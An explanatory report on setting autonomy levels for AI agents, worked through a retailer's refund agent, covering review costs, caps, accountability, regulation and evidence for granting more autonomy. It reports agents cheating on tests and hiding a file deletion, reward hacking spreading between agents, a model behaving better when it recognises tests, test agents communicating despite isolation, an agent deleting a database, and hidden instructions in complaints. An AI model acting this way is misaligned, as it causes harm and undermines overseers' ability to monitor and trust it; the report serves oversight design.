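The break-even point also depends on how much money the retailer recovers after a mistake. If it eventually recovers 70% of what it wrongly pays out, approval is worthwhile only for refunds above about $333. Reviewers may also refuse genuine refunds. If they do this once in every 200 reviews, at a cost of $20 in lost goodwill each time, the effective cost of a review rises to $0.60 and the original $100 break-even point rises to $120.

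Under this formula, the worse reviewers are at catching errors, the fewer refunds they should review, because there is little point in paying for a check that doesn't work. But the agent isn't necessarily safe without review. If reviewers miss most of the errors in an action that could do serious damage, the retailer needs a different safeguard, such as narrower permissions.

Thieves may also work out the limit and start claiming $199. Reviewing a random 5% of refunds below $200 would cost about $11 a day and give staff a chance to notice this.

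### Measuring reliability for each task

The 1% error rate is an average, so the rate on a particular task may be much higher or lower. By OpenAI's November estimates, its agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models. An agent that did equal amounts of both would succeed 52% of the time overall, which is a poor guide to its performance on either task.

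EconoTimes reports that these estimates cover 1 August to 18 October. When OpenAI compared success rates in March and October, it cautioned that researchers may have given their agents different tasks in the two months. A similar problem could affect the comparison between tasks if researchers delegate only simple monitoring jobs but some very difficult coding jobs.

A higher success rate doesn't automatically justify more autonomy. Engineers can test code before using it, so a failed attempt may only lose them some time. But if an agent misses a fault in a training run, the run may waste expensive computing power until someone else notices.

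The refund agent's errors could be just as uneven. Suppose 80% of its refunds are for lost parcels, where it checks the courier's records and is wrong 0.5% of the time. The other 20% are for damaged goods, where it has to judge photographs and is wrong 3% of the time. The overall error rate is still 1%, but the break-even point is $200 for lost parcels and about $33 for damaged goods. With a single limit of $100, staff would review some lost-parcel refunds unnecessarily and miss many damaged-goods refunds worth checking.

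Measuring these rates accurately takes a lot of refunds. If an audit of 600 lost-parcel refunds finds three errors, the best estimate is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%. The break-even point could therefore be from about $70 to $970. The audit also has to be more thorough than an ordinary review, because auditors who miss half the errors will think the agent makes half as many as it does.

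Shavit and colleagues suggest testing each part of a job separately, starting with high-risk actions such as financial transactions. They describe an early agent for solving problems with Amazon's cloud services. The agent's developer tested its information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately.

The retailer could similarly test whether its agent finds the right order, judges the claim correctly and calculates the right amount. If the agent does each of these correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole job right about 97% of the time. Testing the parts helps show where errors come from, but the break-even formula uses the error rate for the whole job. Shavit and colleagues recommend measuring that rate in conditions as close as possible to real use.

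### Is a burst of errors tolerable?

A $40 refund for a lost parcel is well below the $200 break-even point, and at a 0.5% error rate its expected loss is 20 cents. But small losses can add up quickly. In the earlier example, a fault that issued 20 wrong refunds a minute cost the retailer $8,640 during the day and $115,200 overnight.

The retailer therefore also needs to decide how much it is willing to lose in one incident. Suppose the limit is $1,000. With refunds capped at 100 an hour and evenly spaced, the daytime fault costs $720, which is within the limit. The overnight fault costs $9,600 with the same cap, so the agent should pay refunds at night only if the retailer also uses something like the automatic pause, which reduced the loss to $180.

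Small refunds may not need prior approval even if they fail this test. Approval would reduce the loss, but partly by slowing the agent down, since a reviewer who takes 75 seconds per refund can approve at most 48 an hour. A cap also slows the agent, but it costs much less and rarely delays customers on a normal day.

Refunds above $200 need a separate cap, because reviewers will miss some errors. If the payment software allows five such refunds an hour, evenly spaced, the agent can issue only three in the 36 minutes before staff stop it. If each is for $900 and the retailer fails to recover 30% of the money, it loses at most $810, even if the reviewer misses every error.

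The limit should cover all the actions that could go wrong because of the same mistake. An agent that misreads a refund policy might overpay one customer, wrongly refuse another and email both a false explanation. The combined harm could be too great even if each kind of error looked tolerable by itself.

### Who answers for the decision?

Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that someone has an incentive to prevent it. Otherwise the developer, the deployer and the user can each blame the others.

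IMDA holds the organisation that deploys an agent, and the people who oversee the agent, accountable for what it does. It suggests dividing the work within the organisation. For example, senior leaders could decide what agents may be used for, while product teams build and test them and security teams look for weaknesses.

When several people share responsibility for an agent, there may be nobody responsible for the whole. PwC Singapore deals with this by naming an owner for its report-writing agent. Other staff build the system, advise on its risks and review the reports, but the owner must confirm that the agent suits its purpose and has appropriate human oversight.

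At the retailer, the owner could be the head of customer service. She could sign a short document that lists the level for each action, the estimated error rates and the largest loss the limits allow. She would also need the power to change those limits and stop the agent. IMDA advises that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so an employee who can approve refunds of up to $500 couldn't let the agent approve one for $900.

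The owner shouldn't be the employee who reviews individual refunds. If most people in that job would miss most errors, blaming the reviewer does little to prevent the next error. It also gives whoever chose the level less reason to choose a better one.

### Errors too rare to measure

The main weakness of this procedure is that the most serious errors may be too rare for anyone to know how likely they are. Suppose a rare mistake with the agent's deletion tool could wipe the whole customer database and cost the retailer $500,000. If reviewers would catch half of these mistakes, a 50-cent review is worthwhile when the chance of such a mistake is above 1 in 500,000 per deletion. To be 95% confident that the chance is lower than that, the retailer would need to see about 1.5 million deletions without one. At ten deletions a day, this would take about 410 years.

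Expert guesses may differ too much to settle whether an agent needs human approval. If one expert puts the chance of harm at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, the first estimate justifies requiring approval and the second doesn't. A short record of success doesn't help much either. Lemkin had been using Replit's agent for nine days when it deleted his database.

Simulations can produce more data, and IMDA recommends running many varied tests to look for rare but damaging behaviour. But a simulation includes only the situations its designers thought of. Shavit and colleagues warn that the real world has a "long tail" of events that are hard to anticipate, and point out that similar difficulties slowed the introduction of self-driving cars.

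They also warn that companies may feel pressure to adopt agents that usually succeed but fail in rare, important cases. If one retailer stops reviewing deletions and nothing goes wrong for a year, its competitors may see their own reviews as a waste of money. Employees who worry about a rare failure may struggle to justify the cost of preparing for it, because nothing in the company's daily work shows that the risk is real.

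One alternative is to ignore probability and consider only how bad the outcome could be. Dayos did something like this, since none of its three questions is about how likely a mistake is. This avoids relying on a made-up number, but it could lead a company to block almost everything. Even reading a complaint could end in disaster if the message contains hidden instructions and the agent has enough permissions to carry them out.

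It's usually better to change the action so that the worst outcome is less serious. If the database kept deleted records for 30 days, recovering from the same mistake might cost only $2,000 in staff time. Approval would then be worthwhile only if the chance of the mistake was above 1 in 2,000. About 6,000 realistic test deletions without a failure would show that the chance was lower. Making an action reversible therefore reduces its risk and makes that risk easier to measure.

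If the retailer can't do this, it should probably block the action, even if the agent has never got it wrong. This may be too cautious, but employees would need only a few minutes to handle ten deletions a day. The choice is harder when blocking the agent could itself be dangerous, as in a hospital emergency. IMDA accepts that some risk will always remain, and leaves each organisation to judge whether that risk is tolerable.

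### Levels for the refund agent

A mistake in a mass email could do a lot of harm because it could reach all 50,000 customers at once. But reviewing the email takes little work, since a manager needs to check the message and the list of recipients only once. Sending it to 100 customers first, then waiting an hour, would give staff a chance to catch anything the manager missed.

The table gives starting levels, which the retailer can change as it learns more about the agent. It assumes that a review costs $0.50, that reviewers catch half of wrong refunds, and that the retailer is willing to lose up to $1,000 in one incident.

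| Action | Is approval worth its cost? | Is the worst burst tolerable? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read complaints | No | Yes, if the agent can open only the record of the customer who complained | Allow |
| Small refunds: up to $200 for lost parcels or $33 for damaged goods | No | Only with caps and an automatic pause | Allow, with monitoring |
| Large refunds: anything above those amounts | Yes | Yes, with a separate cap on refunds above $200 | Prior approval, with requests waiting overnight |
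| Delete records | Unknown, because the worst error is too rare to measure | No, if the loss could be permanent | Block, and have staff delete records |
| Send mass emails | Yes, because one review covers every recipient | Only if a small batch goes first | The agent drafts the email and a manager approves it |

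## Should some levels of autonomy be ruled out by rule?

The retailer chose to stop its agent from deleting records, but another retailer could allow it, and its customers might never know. Researchers, security agencies and AI companies disagree about whether rules should limit the autonomy businesses can give their agents, and what those rules should forbid.

### A ban on fully autonomous agents

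In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for the strictest rule. They wrote the paper at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

They rank agents by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, a program simply displays the model's text. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches of a program, then which tool to call, then whether to continue to another step. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it. They call this a fully autonomous agent, and argue as follows:

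1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people give up.
2. The more control people give up, the greater the risks, especially to safety.
3. An agent that writes and runs its own code may get around the limits people set.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these risks.
5. Therefore, nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

Mitchell and colleagues support the second premise with product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research, which they sorted under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and security. They found that autonomy increases many risks but can also increase some benefits, including efficiency. This kind of review can show that a risk goes up with autonomy, but not by how much.

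The third premise is the most persuasive. At the lower levels, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes its own code may find a route that nobody thought to block. OpenAI meant to keep its test agents off the internet and apart from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway.

The fourth premise looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Programming agents such as Claude Code write and run code, and adopting them appears to have raised output at Microsoft. Even if autonomy explains only part of that gain, it's hard to argue that such agents have no clear benefit.

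Mitchell and colleagues could reply that these products aren't fully autonomous, because their definition is ambiguous. In one place it covers any model that creates and runs new code, and in another only systems that can do so "beyond predefined constraints". The broad version would ban ordinary programming agents, while the narrow one, which is much easier to defend, would ban only agents that people can't confine. The narrow ban would be hard to enforce, since a developer may not know that a constraint is flawed until an agent gets around it.

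Neither version covers the refund agent, which could pay out $384,000 overnight but doesn't count as fully autonomous because it only uses tools the retailer gives it.

The broad ban also doesn't follow for narrow, reversible tasks. Suppose an agent renames 10,000 product photos overnight by writing a script and running it on a copy of the folder, with no access to anything else. If it ruins every photo, staff delete the copy and lose a night's work. The second premise holds here, since more autonomy does increase the risk, but the risk is still tiny. The ban follows only if the added risk also outweighs the benefit, which it doesn't for this task.

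Anthropic's February 2026 study also suggests that autonomy is a poor guide to danger. Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. By these scores, a ban that started with the most autonomous agents would stop the meeting reminders before the chemical handling. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

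Mitchell and colleagues also describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. The incident is a good argument for an independent check before an irreversible action, but a weaker one for banning agents that write code, because the danger didn't depend on the computers being able to write code.

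Some supporters of full autonomy hope that highly capable AI will help end hunger or limit climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. That seems right, since neither goal obviously requires people to give up their veto over the system.

### Low-risk tasks only

Another approach is to restrict the tasks agents do, however they are built. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent approved for such a task shouldn't be able to move on to riskier work by itself, and people, not the agent, should decide when it needs approval. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider whether they could drop a repetitive task, which may be safer than automating it.

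Their best argument is that nobody can yet test agents well enough to trust them with more autonomy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of security tests, that tests only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. The retailer can still limit the damage a failure would do, even if it can't measure how often an agent will fail.

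Taken literally, this advice would rule out the refund agent, because it pays out money and reads customers' names, addresses and complaints, some of which may mention an illness. But the same guidance recommends human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The agencies probably intend the limit as a starting point, with human approval as a safeguard for organisations that go further.

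The main objection is that keeping agents away from important work can also cause harm. A hospital might have too few staff to check every prescription for dangerous drug combinations, and an agent that caught some of them could save lives even if it missed others. The guidance would be more useful if it compared the agent's risks with those of the people or software that would otherwise do the job.

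It is also unclear when the limit should end, because the agencies advise caution until security practices, tests and standards mature but don't give a date or a measure of maturity. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency helped to write the guidance, so it is official advice in the United States too, though it isn't law in any of the five countries.

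### A duty to be able to intervene

Anthropic argues that it's "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns", such as approval of every action, and that rules should focus on whether people can intervene effectively. So that people can do this, it wants developers to show users what an agent is doing, give them simple ways to redirect it, and keep studying agents after release.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in opposing mandatory approval, which would make its agents slower and less attractive to customers. But its criticism has held up reasonably well. In its August experiment, an automated check blocked many more of the dangerous commands than people did. If a law that required human approval and treated it as sufficient had passed in February, companies could have complied by using the less effective method.

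There is less evidence that people monitor agents well, especially outside programming. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort than it does in programming. So a regulator shouldn't assume a monitoring habit that works for programmers will also work for a bank.

The proposal could be quite strict if regulators enforced it, although it sounds lenient. PocketOS would have failed to meet its requirements, since nobody can intervene in a deletion that takes nine seconds. The retailer would also fail if its agent paid refunds all night with no automatic pause and nobody on duty.

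A regulator could test this by planting a fault without warning and measuring how much harm it would have done before the agent stopped. Suppose the retailer has promised to keep the loss from any one incident below $1,000. If the planted fault would have cost $9,600, the retailer fails, however many approval buttons it has. Without such a test, a company could claim effective oversight because it has a dashboard, even if nobody looks at it.

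### Certificates of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a specific combination of model, instructions, tools and setting. The issuer could be a government agency such as Britain's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case" with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. If the agent passed, the issuer would attach the certificate to the agent's technical records, where other developers and agents could read it. If the agent failed, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

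Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to determine an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and counts as level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. Otherwise, it repeats the tasks with slightly more help from a tester each time, starting with simple approvals. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to pass.

This test measures how much help an agent needs, but a certificate is supposed to limit what the agent does without help. An agent might need a person's approval to do its job well and still be able to act badly without that approval. So the issuer should also check whether software enforces the limit, for example by trying to make the agent pay a $900 refund without approval.

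A certificate is also a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do. Two refund agents might both have level 4 certificates, but an overnight fault would cost far more in the one without a cap on refunds. Similarly, Feng and colleagues consider an agent that can earn money once a user clicks to approve it about as risky as one that earns money on its own.

Keeping certificates up to date could be difficult because a new tool or setting can invalidate one. If the retailer changes its agent once a month and each review takes two weeks, it will spend 24 weeks of the year waiting for reviews. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster process for minor updates, but even a small change, such as adding a tool that deletes records, can matter a lot.

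Certificates wouldn't forbid anything by themselves, but a law could require them for certain work, or a payment provider could refuse refund requests from agents certified above level 4. Certificates would probably be most useful to a buyer who can't inspect an agent's code, provided they also listed the agent's permissions and spending limits.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

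The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. For a refund agent, that might mean finishing the current customer's record before stopping, so that a refund already sent isn't listed as unpaid.

Article 14 doesn't ban any level of autonomy or say how quickly people must be able to stop a system. But an agent at level 5 on the scale by Feng and colleagues would probably struggle to comply, because its user can only switch it off, not correct it. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is the closest the article comes to requiring prior approval.

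The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone probably won't prevent it.

The European Commission explains that agents aren't a separate category under the Act, but that its general rules for AI systems and models cover them. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists eight areas:

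- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Some AI systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules also count as high-risk.

Refunds for online shopping probably fall outside these areas, though other laws, such as data protection law, still apply. An agent that ranks job applicants probably falls inside, even if a person makes every final decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Cuatrecasas describes them, a company can't avoid the high-risk category by adding human involvement. Arthur Cox, another law firm, adds that regulators should assess complex systems of agents as a whole. The guidelines, dated 19 May 2026, aren't strictly binding, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026).

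Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Its duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market by those dates can generally continue without meeting the requirements until their design changes significantly. This exemption may not last long for agents, since developers often change them.

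The Act's requirements may amount to a ban on some agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. For example, a recruitment agent might save notes about past applicants and gradually rank new ones differently. If its developer can't find out why, the agent would be unlawful at any level of autonomy once the duties apply.

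In a joint statement of 16 November, the European Commission's science and ethics advisers call for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where a use of AI is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse (described in DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency*, 2026). These criteria would cover an agent that can wipe a retailer's customer database, but the Act's list of purposes probably would not.

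### What each rule would allow

The proposals give quite different answers for three agents the retailer might use.

| Rule | Refund agent at night, with caps and an automatic pause | Programming agent in a sealed test copy | Agent that can permanently delete customer records alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on agents that write and run code | Allows it | Forbids it under the broad definition | Allows it if it only uses fixed tools |
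| Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Probably forbids it | Allows it if the copy holds no sensitive data | Forbids it |
| Someone or something must be able to intervene in time | Allows it if the pause works | Allows it | Forbids it |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Probably don't apply | Probably don't apply | Probably don't apply |

The third agent is the most dangerous, but a ban on writing code wouldn't stop it and the EU's oversight duties probably wouldn't cover it. The duty to be able to intervene gives the most sensible results here, as long as an automatic pause counts. It would work less well for a recruitment agent that slowly becomes biased, because people could intervene at any time but wouldn't know they needed to. The EU's approach suits that case better, since it applies to recruitment however slowly the harm develops.

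### Competition and fixed rules

A company that limits its agents may lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose two retailers can each save $100,000 a year by letting agents edit and delete customer records without review. Each would then face a 1% chance per year of an accident that does $20 million of harm. The retailer would pay $2 million of that, and its customers would bear the rest.

Dropping the review saves each retailer $100,000 a year and exposes it to an expected cost of only $20,000, so each has a financial reason to drop it. But the expected cost to everyone is $200,000, twice the saving. A retailer that keeps the review has to charge more than its rival or accept a lower profit. A common rule removes this disadvantage because both have to pay for the review.

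Making the retailer pay for all the harm would also give it a reason to keep the review, without anyone specifying which safeguards it needs. But this works only if the retailer has $20 million or insurance for that amount. A business with $50,000 in the bank can lose no more than that, so the threat of a larger bill may not change its decision.

A common rule also has to apply to foreign competitors. If European retailers must review deletions and foreign ones selling to the same customers don't, the European ones still lose business. This is one argument for international rules. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Brussels is interested in a global AI deal after the US midterm elections.

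The argument from competition doesn't show which rule to adopt, and a bad common rule leads every company to make the same mistake. If a 2025 law had banned full autonomy under the broad definition, it would now forbid many ordinary programming tools. The delay to the EU's duties shows the opposite problem, since agents spread while companies were still waiting for standards explaining how to comply.

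A rule is likely to last longer if it limits the harm without specifying how to prevent it. For example, it could forbid agents from taking any irreversible action that might cost other people more than $100,000 unless an independent check can block the action first. The check could be a person today and better software later. As agents change, regulators would still need to review the threshold and test whether the checks work.

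## When should autonomy be raised or lowered?

The retailer based the refund agent's starting levels on rough estimates, and it will soon have better evidence. If a month passes without a wrong refund, the head of customer service may want to let the agent pay larger refunds without approval. Whether she should depends on how many refunds the agent handled, how carefully anyone checked them, and whether next month's will be similar.

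### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent gets a share p of its refunds wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that it gets n refunds in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of 300 correct refunds in a row is about 5%. A retailer that sees 300 correct refunds and no wrong ones can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for other numbers:

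highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

Suppose the retailer has a single approval limit of $100, which is the break-even limit for a 1% error rate under the earlier formula. If a review still costs $0.50 and catches half the errors, raising the limit to $500 requires an error rate of 0.2% or less. To demonstrate that error rate, the agent needs about 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 correct refunds in a row.

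The agent handles 1,500 refunds in just over three days, but most are small and are little evidence of how well it judges a $400 claim. If five refunds an hour fall between $100 and $500, the agent needs nearly 38 eight-hour days to handle 1,500 of them.

Good agents will often fail this test. An agent with an error rate of 0.1%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of processing 1,500 refunds without a mistake. A longer trial could allow one mistake, since a single mistake in about 2,400 refunds supports the same conclusion. But the retailer should choose the length before the trial starts. If it restarts the count after every mistake and stops at the first clean run, even an agent that isn't good enough will eventually pass.

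A clean record may also leave out errors that nobody looked for or noticed. If reviewers notice half of the wrong refunds, the retailer needs 3,000 refunds with no errors found instead of 1,500. If they notice 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, the retailer needs about 11,000.

The tools that government testers use to detect cheating may also miss cases. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to count how often models cheat in its evaluations, and therefore treats the counts as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its review tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others.

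### Harms too rare to test for

Some failures, like the deletion of the customer database, are too rare for a track record to rule out. Suppose the retailer wants evidence that the chance of an email sending a private complaint to the whole mailing list is below 1 in 100,000. The agent would need to send about 300,000 emails without a leak, which would take 625 eight-hour days at the normal rate.

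The test could also cause the harm it is supposed to rule out. If the chance is exactly 1 in 100,000, the retailer should expect about three leaks during the test.

If the email tool accepts only the address on the order, the agent can't write to the mailing list, whatever its record. A good record can justify fewer checks on actions whose worst outcome the retailer could recover from, but not removing the limits that prevent a disaster.

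### When the record stops applying

The rule of 3 ÷ n assumes that future refunds will resemble past ones and that the same agent will handle them. The second assumption fails when the retailer or its supplier changes the model.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026, shows how much models can differ. One test measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

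Even models from one company can differ in how often they cheat. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, though the plausible range for the newer model is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%. A retailer that switched to a cheaper model could easily get one that cheats more often than the model it replaced.

These rates don't predict how often an agent will cheat on refunds. An average of 4% over 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in all of them, or that it always cheats in one and never in the others. In the second case, the retailer would need to know whether that one scenario resembles its own work. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

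A more capable model isn't necessarily more dependable either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released over about two years, running each task five times. Accuracy improved much more than reliability, which rose moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on general assistant tasks. In the customer service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation. These results come from only two benchmarks, and a model judged the violations, but the customer service tests are fairly close to the retailer's situation.

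The researchers scored how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it always solves a task or never does, and 0 if it solves the task half the time. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. All the models scored low, so one correct answer to an unusual complaint is weak evidence that the agent will handle the next similar complaint correctly. Even after five correct answers in a row, the agent could plausibly fail 45% of the time.

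Small changes in wording also matter. Many of the models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that timed out, but did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. An employee who tidies the wording of the refund policy may therefore change how the agent applies it. Singapore's IMDA recommends a formal process for managing changes because small ones can have large effects.

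After a change of model or instructions, the retailer can test the new version on 1,500 old complaints for which it knows the right answer, instead of waiting another 38 days for evidence. At a minute each, this takes 25 hours, or less if several copies run at once. The test would catch many problems, but old complaints don't include the newest kinds of fraud, and the recorded answers must be correct. In the customer service benchmark, the researchers had to leave out 24 of the original 50 tasks because they contained errors.

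A new model may also be harder to monitor. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Staff who rely on reading an agent's reasoning may then catch fewer mistakes, even if the agent makes no more than before.

#### New tools and new kinds of work

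If the 1,500 refunds included only ten for damaged goods, the agent could plausibly get 26% of damaged-goods claims wrong despite its perfect record. The retailer needs a separate count for each kind of claim, and a new count when the agent gets a new tool, since nobody has seen how the agent uses it.

Good behaviour may not carry over to new work. Companies train models to be honest and to respect limits, but Lindsey reports that this training often generalises poorly. For example, Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So an agent that carefully follows the refund policy might still ignore the policy on changing bank details.

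Working with other agents is another new situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see their teammates' submissions, some of which were attempts to cheat an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated.

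In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. The tasks offered a way to cheat, which many real tasks may not. Still, the retailer shouldn't assume that ten agents sharing notes will behave like ten working separately.

#### Customers and tests

Raising the limit can change what customers do. If thieves learn to claim just under the new limit, the agent will face $499 claims unlike any in its record.

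The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may also behave better when its situation looks like a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers, describes an example from Anthropic. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this ability by altering the model's internal activity, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases.

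The retailer can't alter a model it rents from a supplier, but it can make its tests look like ordinary work by using real complaints instead of invented ones with names like "Test Customer". It should also give more weight to results from live refunds, as long as someone has checked them properly.

### Trust can grow while attention falls

People usually give an agent more autonomy after a period without problems. But reviewers may become less careful during that period, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts. The retailer could then conclude that the agent has improved when reviewers are just catching fewer of its mistakes.

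Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, so they reject one refund in 400. A year later, the agent's error rate has doubled to 1%, but the reviewers are bored and catch only a tenth of the errors, so they reject one refund in 1,000. Judged by rejections alone, the agent looks two and a half times better than it did a year earlier.

IMDA recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. A sudden rise in overrides is a useful warning, because it usually means the agent has become worse or reviewers disagree with the policy. A fall is ambiguous, though response times help a little in interpreting it. If a careful review takes 75 seconds and a reviewer approves $400 refunds in five, she probably isn't reading them. But a slow reviewer may just be doing something else.

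Planted errors can separate the two explanations, because they show what share of mistakes reviewers catch. The retailer can then correct the agent's record:

estimated error rate = share of refunds rejected as wrong ÷ share of planted errors caught

In the second year of the example, this gives 0.1% ÷ 10% = 1%, which is the true rate. The estimate will usually be less exact. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a catch rate from 27% to 73%. That range still distinguishes her from someone who catches one in seven.

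Planted errors show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes the retailer thought to plant. They could also help reviewers catch real mistakes, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers detected more hidden defects just after seeing an obvious one.

Near misses provide evidence sooner than serious failures because they are more common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. About 79% describe no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% describe severe harm, a ratio of about 23 to one. Nobody has verified the reports, and a model rated their severity. The true ratio is probably higher, since harmless mistakes get less publicity.

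For the refund agent, a near miss might be an attempt to refund more than the customer paid. The payment tool blocks the attempt, so the retailer loses nothing and a record of losses wouldn't show it. But ten such attempts in a month suggest that the agent is misreading orders, which could also cause errors that the tool doesn't block. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to prioritise reviewing cases where a safeguard or a person stopped an agent.

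### A review cycle for the refund agent

The same guidance recommends deploying agents in phases, with access and autonomy increasing as operators come to understand them. It also recommends that organisations keep evaluating each agent to decide when to expand its role, and withdraw autonomy and access after failures. This is sensible, but the agencies don't say how much evidence an organisation needs before each step. The retailer has to choose its own numbers, and should write them down before the trial starts and anyone has a reason to bend them.

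For refunds between $100 and $500, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Trial without live effects | Staff decide each case, and the agent records what it would have paid | 300 cases without an error |
| Prior approval | The agent proposes a refund and waits | 1,500 audited refunds without an error |
| Monitoring | The agent pays while a person watches | A month without a serious near miss, and staff stop a planted fault within 36 minutes |
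| Sampling | The agent pays, and staff later check a random quarter | None, but the permission expires after 90 days |

The first stage carries little risk because the agent can't pay anyone. But when the agent and an employee disagree, the employee may be wrong, so a third person should settle those cases. The trial also can't show how customers would respond to emails the agent never sent.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves beyond a pilot, and raising those minimums as its autonomy increases. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but it would be unacceptable working alone.

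Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also expanded in stages. It tested its cars with a person behind the wheel, then carried passengers without one in limited areas, and later added more cities. The comparison with refunds is imperfect, mainly because a crash is hard to miss but a wrong refund looks like a correct one. A year with no known failures is therefore stronger evidence of reliability for taxis than for refunds.

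The rule of 3 ÷ n also applies to driverless cars. If human drivers have about one fatal crash every 100 million miles, a company's cars would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they are safer. The company therefore has to rely partly on more frequent events, such as minor crashes, just as the retailer should count near misses.

#### Moving up

Before dropping prior approval, the retailer should check how much it would save. With 40 of these refunds a day, approval costs $20. If the refunds average $200 and the agent is wrong 0.1% of the time, reviewers save about $4 a day by catching half of the errors. Checking a quarter of the refunds afterwards instead would cost $5 a day. Dropping approval would therefore save about $11 a day, or less than $3,000 a year.

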